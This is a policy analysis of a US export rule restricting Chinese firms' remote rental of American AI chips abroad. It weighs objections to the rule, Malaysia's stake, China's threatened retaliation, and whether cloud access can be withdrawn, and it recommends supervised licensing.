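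Section 744.24 covers foreign providers that use American chips, so CSET's warning that customers would move to foreign providers is a weaker objection to it than to a rule binding only US persons. A foreign provider can legally avoid the section only by using chips that are not subject to the EAR, and Noah Tan says China has a severe shortage of its own chips for export. He worries more about the longer term, when data-centre owners in Southeast Asia may choose Chinese chips to avoid American compliance work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that five American companies own more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. That makes a rapid move to Chinese suppliers unlikely, but the rest is still a large market for Huawei once it has chips to spare.

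The concern that a cutoff would push China towards self-sufficiency is a weaker objection now that Beijing is already pursuing that goal aggressively. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs*, China has banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. Cutting off rentals could still help Huawei, because ByteDance and Tencent might spend at home what they now spend abroad and adapt their software to Huawei's chips. While memory is scarce, more orders won't lead to many more chips. In 2028 the same orders might fund a much larger industry, so this drawback of the rule is likely to grow.

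CSET's last concern was that the United States would lose sight of what Chinese developers were doing. It is hard to find evidence that the US could see much in the first place. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that BIS was still mapping how Chinese companies rented chips overseas. The supply-side article in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses rented computing power without customer checks or something similar.

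American intelligence agencies may know more than BIS because, as Noah Tan notes, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them collect information on foreigners from American cloud providers. But this supports allowing rentals from American companies more than from a small operator in Johor. BIS could even learn more under the November rule if it grants some licences and requires reports in return. If it refuses them all, honest customers will leave and BIS will learn little about the rest.

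### Nvidia, Malaysia and Beijing

According to Noah Tan, Nvidia argues that broad access to American chips makes foreign developers depend on American technology. Supporters of restriction reply that the same chips help Chinese developers catch up and take customers from American ones. Both effects seem likely. A developer can build its software around Nvidia's chips and still compete with OpenAI, so broad access may help Nvidia while hurting American AI developers.

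Nvidia says its operations, finance and compliance teams clear all its cloud partners before they receive any products, according to *ByteDance's $2.5 billion Malaysia play exposes the limits of AI export controls* (2026). But clearing a provider doesn't determine who its customers should be. Aolani had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025.

Malaysia's government has mostly cooperated. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the rule would give investors "clear direction", AsiaOne reported. He was also considering a law to let the government monitor how data centres use advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Tan Ai Leng's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) reported that after BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies, Malaysia's investment agency prepared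 to advise data centres not to host them, lease space to them or provide them with services. That advice would go further than the Entity List, which doesn't generally prohibit leasing space to a listed company.

Malaysia has a lot to lose either way. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa (2026) in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". That is one anonymous person's guess, but a property consultant in Johor also expected projects that depend on Chinese customers to have trouble raising money.

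China's government opposes the rule. A foreign ministry spokesman called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persists. The threat is credible because China responded to the 2025 ownership rule by restricting exports of rare earths, according to Noah Tan, and Washington then suspended that rule. Tan adds that China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need. If Beijing responds the same way this time, the United States may have to choose between the rental rule and its supply of magnets.

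Noah Tan concludes that the United States will eventually need some limit on cloud access if it keeps trying to restrict China's access to frontier AI. He would begin with strict customer checks on listed companies and their affiliates, and have BIS examine licence applications only for clusters large enough to train frontier models. His approach is much closer to Egan and Heim's proposal than to section 744.24.

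### Can access be withdrawn?

Heim and Egan preferred renting out computing power to exporting chips, mainly because a rental can be stopped at any time. They noted, however, that mechanisms built into future chips might also allow some control after export.

But the US government can disconnect a customer only by getting the provider to do it. BIS can order an American cloud company to stop a service if the law gives it the authority, and can punish the company if it refuses. In Osaka, BIS has to persuade the operator to disconnect the developer, by threatening the operator's future supply of chips. Such threats can work. According to The Decoder, the US government made the Emirati company G42 sell its stakes in Chinese firms, including ByteDance, in 2024 to keep its access to Nvidia chips. The US had that leverage because G42 needed more chips, and would have had it even if G42 had been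 using the chips itself.

Long contracts make it harder to cut off access. Noah Tan says Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's capacity for five to seven years. Developers, lenders and power companies have planned around the rental income, and their governments will object if Washington suddenly ends it. Customers who expect a cut-off also prepare for it by finishing training runs early or learning to use other chips. Tan argues that Washington can cut off access only once, so it shouldn't do so for a small gain. Licensing makes the choice less final, since BIS could approve a one-year rental and refuse to renew it, but each refusal would give Chinese companies another reason to stop relying on American chips.

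The ability to withdraw rented computing power is therefore a stronger argument for allowing some supervised rentals than for ending them. It also counts against the current mix of American policies. BIS will consider allowing sales of H200s to data centres in China, where it can't get them back, while its November rule requires a licence for large rentals of the same chips in Osaka by Chinese companies. If control matters most, BIS should be more willing to approve the rental than the sale. It could license H200 rentals for a year at a time, on condition that the provider reports each customer's use, and keep the chips out of China.
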